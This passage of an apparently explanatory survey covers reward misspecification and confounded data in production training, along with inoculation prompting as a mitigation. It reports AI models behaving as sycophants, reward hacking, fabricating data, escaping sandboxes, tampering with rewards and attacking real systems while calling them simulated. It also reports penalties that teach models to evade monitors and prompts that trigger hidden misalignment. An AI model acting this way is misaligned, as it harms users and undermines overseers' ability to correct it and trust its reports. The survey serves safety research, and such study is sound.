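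## Reports from large-scale and production training

Developers of commercial models have described several cases in which training rewarded something they had not intended to reward. They responded by removing rewards, repairing training environments or changing prompts, and often made several of these changes at once. In most of these cases the reward scored some outputs wrongly, so the cases provide little evidence about what happens when the reward is correct but the data is confounded. The developers are also reporting on their own work, and they seldom include a control run.

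### An added reward in GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines many reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

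The problem here was mainly the reward. User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, and an answer that earns a thumbs-up only for agreeing gets too high a score.

Adding a reward can weaken an existing one even if the existing one's weight stays the same. OpenAI gives no weights or variances, but the formula that Ichihara and colleagues derived for GRPO illustrates the effect. A reward used alone has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding a second reward with the same standard deviation lowers that correlation to 0.71 if the two rewards are uncorrelated, and to 0.5 if they conflict, with a correlation of −0.5.

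Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the combined model also did well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they can share the new reward's bias. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

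OpenAI changed the system prompt two days after releasing the GPT‑4o update and began restoring the previous model the next day. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also announced changes to training techniques. Restoring the old model undid every part of the update at once, so we can't tell from this how much of the sycophancy came from the new reward. OpenAI calls its explanation of the sycophancy an early assessment.

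### A wrong reward that spread into the data

A second OpenAI case shows why removing a bad reward may not be enough. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in "Nerdy", an optional personality that accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that personality.

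To find the cause, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with the creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. The outputs could also have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than scoring two copies of an answer that differ only in the word.

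OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company reuses some model outputs in supervised fine-tuning and found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model trained on such data can learn to mention creatures by imitation, even after the developer removes the reward.

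OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction against using these words to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool. The company reports no separate results for these repairs. It does report a drop in creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking after it retired the Nerdy personality, but that retirement changed how people used the model without changing what it had learned.

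### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model kept adding disclaimers and caveats to gain a reward meant to encourage honesty. That reward was wrong because it increased for caveats that did not make the answer more honest.

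The model also wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that did not mention one. Anthropic attributes this to environments whose prompts included a reviewer. This behavior may be closer to a case of confounded data, since a note to a reviewer can be appropriate when there is one. But Anthropic does not say whether the notes deserved the reward they earned in those environments.

Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments. Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids having to train a habit away. Some of Mishra and colleagues' models kept their habit even after 200 steps of training on shuffled questions. Anthropic doesn't report a second run from the same checkpoint with the old environments, which would have shown whether the changes were necessary.

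By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and put them back only after repair. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Repairing an environment can mean changing the task, the scoring or both, but Anthropic does not give separate results for each kind of repair.

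Penalizing exploits instead of removing them also risks teaching the model to evade detection. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) cites earlier work in which penalties led to either honesty or evasion of the monitor. After incidents in summer 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to its higher-risk environments to detect attempts to escape them, and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

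### Training on environments known to be flawed

Anthropic also tested what might happen without these repairs. It trained an Opus-class model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of the company's released models.

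In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that the deliberately trained model carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38 percent of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26 to 52 percent). None of eight production models did so in any run.

The comparison with the starting model suggests that the flawed environments are a likely cause. It does not measure how well repairing them works, because the starting model also had less training. To measure that, Anthropic would need to train another copy of the starting model for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

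### A belief that was correct in training

An incident with Claude Mythos 5 may be the closest production case to confounded data. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model attacked real systems while repeatedly describing them as simulated. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training environments are simulations.

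In some training tasks with simulated websites and applications, the intended solution was sometimes unavailable, and Mythos 5 fabricated data or bypassed warnings while trying to finish. In certain tasks of this kind, the model excused risky or dishonest acts by calling the setting simulated in about 0.65 percent of episodes early in training and 0.14 percent late in training. This decline suggests that the reward did not consistently reinforce the excuse. Anthropic found no single root cause.

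Anthropic also has environments designed to teach models to respect limits. In one type, developers make an existing task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. If every training task had a solution, a model that never gave up could get as much reward as one that respected limits. The impossible versions give these two policies different rewards, much as moving the coin does in CoinRun, though here the developer also has to change what is rewarded.

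Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments, and another without them but with a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it much more usable. Since the two versions differed in both their data and their rewards, it's unclear which change caused the decline, if either did.

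A follow-up experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. It measured *biased reasoning*, the tendency to interpret evidence selectively to justify an action. A model graded the responses from 1 to 10, where 1 was the best score.

| Model | Median score | Mean score |
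|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 6 | 5.2 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2 | 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.1 |

The released model came from the same checkpoint and also improved, by about 1.1 points on average. The version with more alignment environments improved by a further 1.3 points. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the early environments out of Mythos 5. However, the experiment appears to compare only one model of each kind, and the company does not say whether the two had the same rewards on their other tasks.

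### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

Developers can also change what a model learns by changing the training prompt without changing the reward. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction to the training prompt that requests the unwanted behavior or calls it acceptable, then remove the instruction after training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic's risk reports describe its use in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also repaired environments for Mythos Preview, so the effect of the prompts can't be isolated in that model.

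Changing the instruction in a training prompt changes the situation in which the model learns a behavior. If the prompt asks for a general solution and the model earns reward by exploiting the test, training teaches it to exploit tests when people ask for general solutions. But if the prompt asks only for code that passes the test, the same output follows the instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this method as moving the triggers for the harmful behavior outside the standard range of prompts.

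The instruction can also reduce how much training changes the model. Suppose a model exploits the test in 1 percent of responses to an ordinary prompt and in 90 percent of responses to a prompt that asks for the exploit. Training then raises the rate to 99 percent on whichever prompt the developer uses. The increase in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, is 9.2 with the ordinary prompt and 2.4 with the instruction. Even if all of the 2.4 increase carried over to ordinary prompts, the model would exploit the test in only 10 percent of responses to them.

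In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found some support for this explanation in supervised fine-tuning. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, inoculation reduced reward hacking even though none of the instructions had drawn any out beforehand, so the smaller change in log-odds can't be the whole explanation.

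Part of the benefit may come from using any fixed prompt in training and removing it afterwards, according to work cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. But Wichers and colleagues got much worse results with unrelated instructions, such as one about which programming language to avoid, so the content of the instruction matters too.

### Inoculation on confounded data

In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews that were correctly labeled but confounded. The correlation was of the same kind as in Africa and Mani's experiment. Reviews that mentioned ambiance had high sentiment scores in training and low ones in the test, and here the training data had no exceptions.

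During training, the inoculation prompt was an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance. The best version recovered most of the accuracy that the model otherwise lost to the spurious correlation. Prompts that described the correlation specifically worked better than vague ones, and prompts that named a different concept, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

Reweighting could not have balanced this dataset, because it contained no low-scoring reviews that mentioned ambiance. Inoculation can therefore help when the data has no examples that separate the task from the shortcut, but the developer has to know the shortcut well enough to describe it.

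The wording of the instruction can also matter. In another experiment, training the model on math problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct made it more likely to agree with wrong answers. Inoculation with "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this sycophancy, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective.

### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

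In reinforcement learning, the instruction also affects which responses the policy generates. Khalifa and colleagues added an inoculating sentence to the prompts in their arithmetic task, where models could rewrite the test. During training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited the loophole in nearly all rollouts. Without the sentence at evaluation, the exploit almost disappeared.

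A model that exploits the loophole in nearly every training rollout gets little practice at the intended task, so the method may prevent a bad habit without teaching the skill the developer wanted.

Recontextualization avoids some of this by changing the prompt between sampling and training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* lists it among existing training methods. Wichers and colleagues outline a version in which the policy answers the ordinary prompt, but the update treats the response as an answer to a prompt that requests the unwanted behavior. The policy is therefore not asked to cheat while it generates responses. However, because the responses come from a different prompt than the one used in the update, the update no longer exactly follows the gradient of the expected reward. Wichers and colleagues left tests of this version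 to future work.

Ordinary inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models earned reward for dangerous advice, and inoculation prompting limited misalignment under a neutral prompt about as well as the paper's own method. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a 2026 result by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation only partly protected against reward hacking.

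### When the behavior returns

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behavior in the model and make it depend on the prompt. Tan and colleagues tested this in another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They fine-tuned models on insecure code, which can lead to misalignment well beyond coding, and inoculated them with a system prompt describing a malicious assistant. The models behaved normally under default prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back. Prompts about writing code also partly brought it back, including one that said the model wrote secure code.

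*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in response to certain triggers. A developer who tests only with ordinary prompts could miss it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites a study in which statements resembling an inoculation prompt triggered misalignment even when they meant the opposite.

The goblin case also shows that a rewarded behavior can spread beyond the prompt used in training. The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, but the passages that OpenAI published do not ask for goblins, whereas an inoculation prompt would. The model may therefore have learned the creature words as a general habit instead of a response to an instruction.
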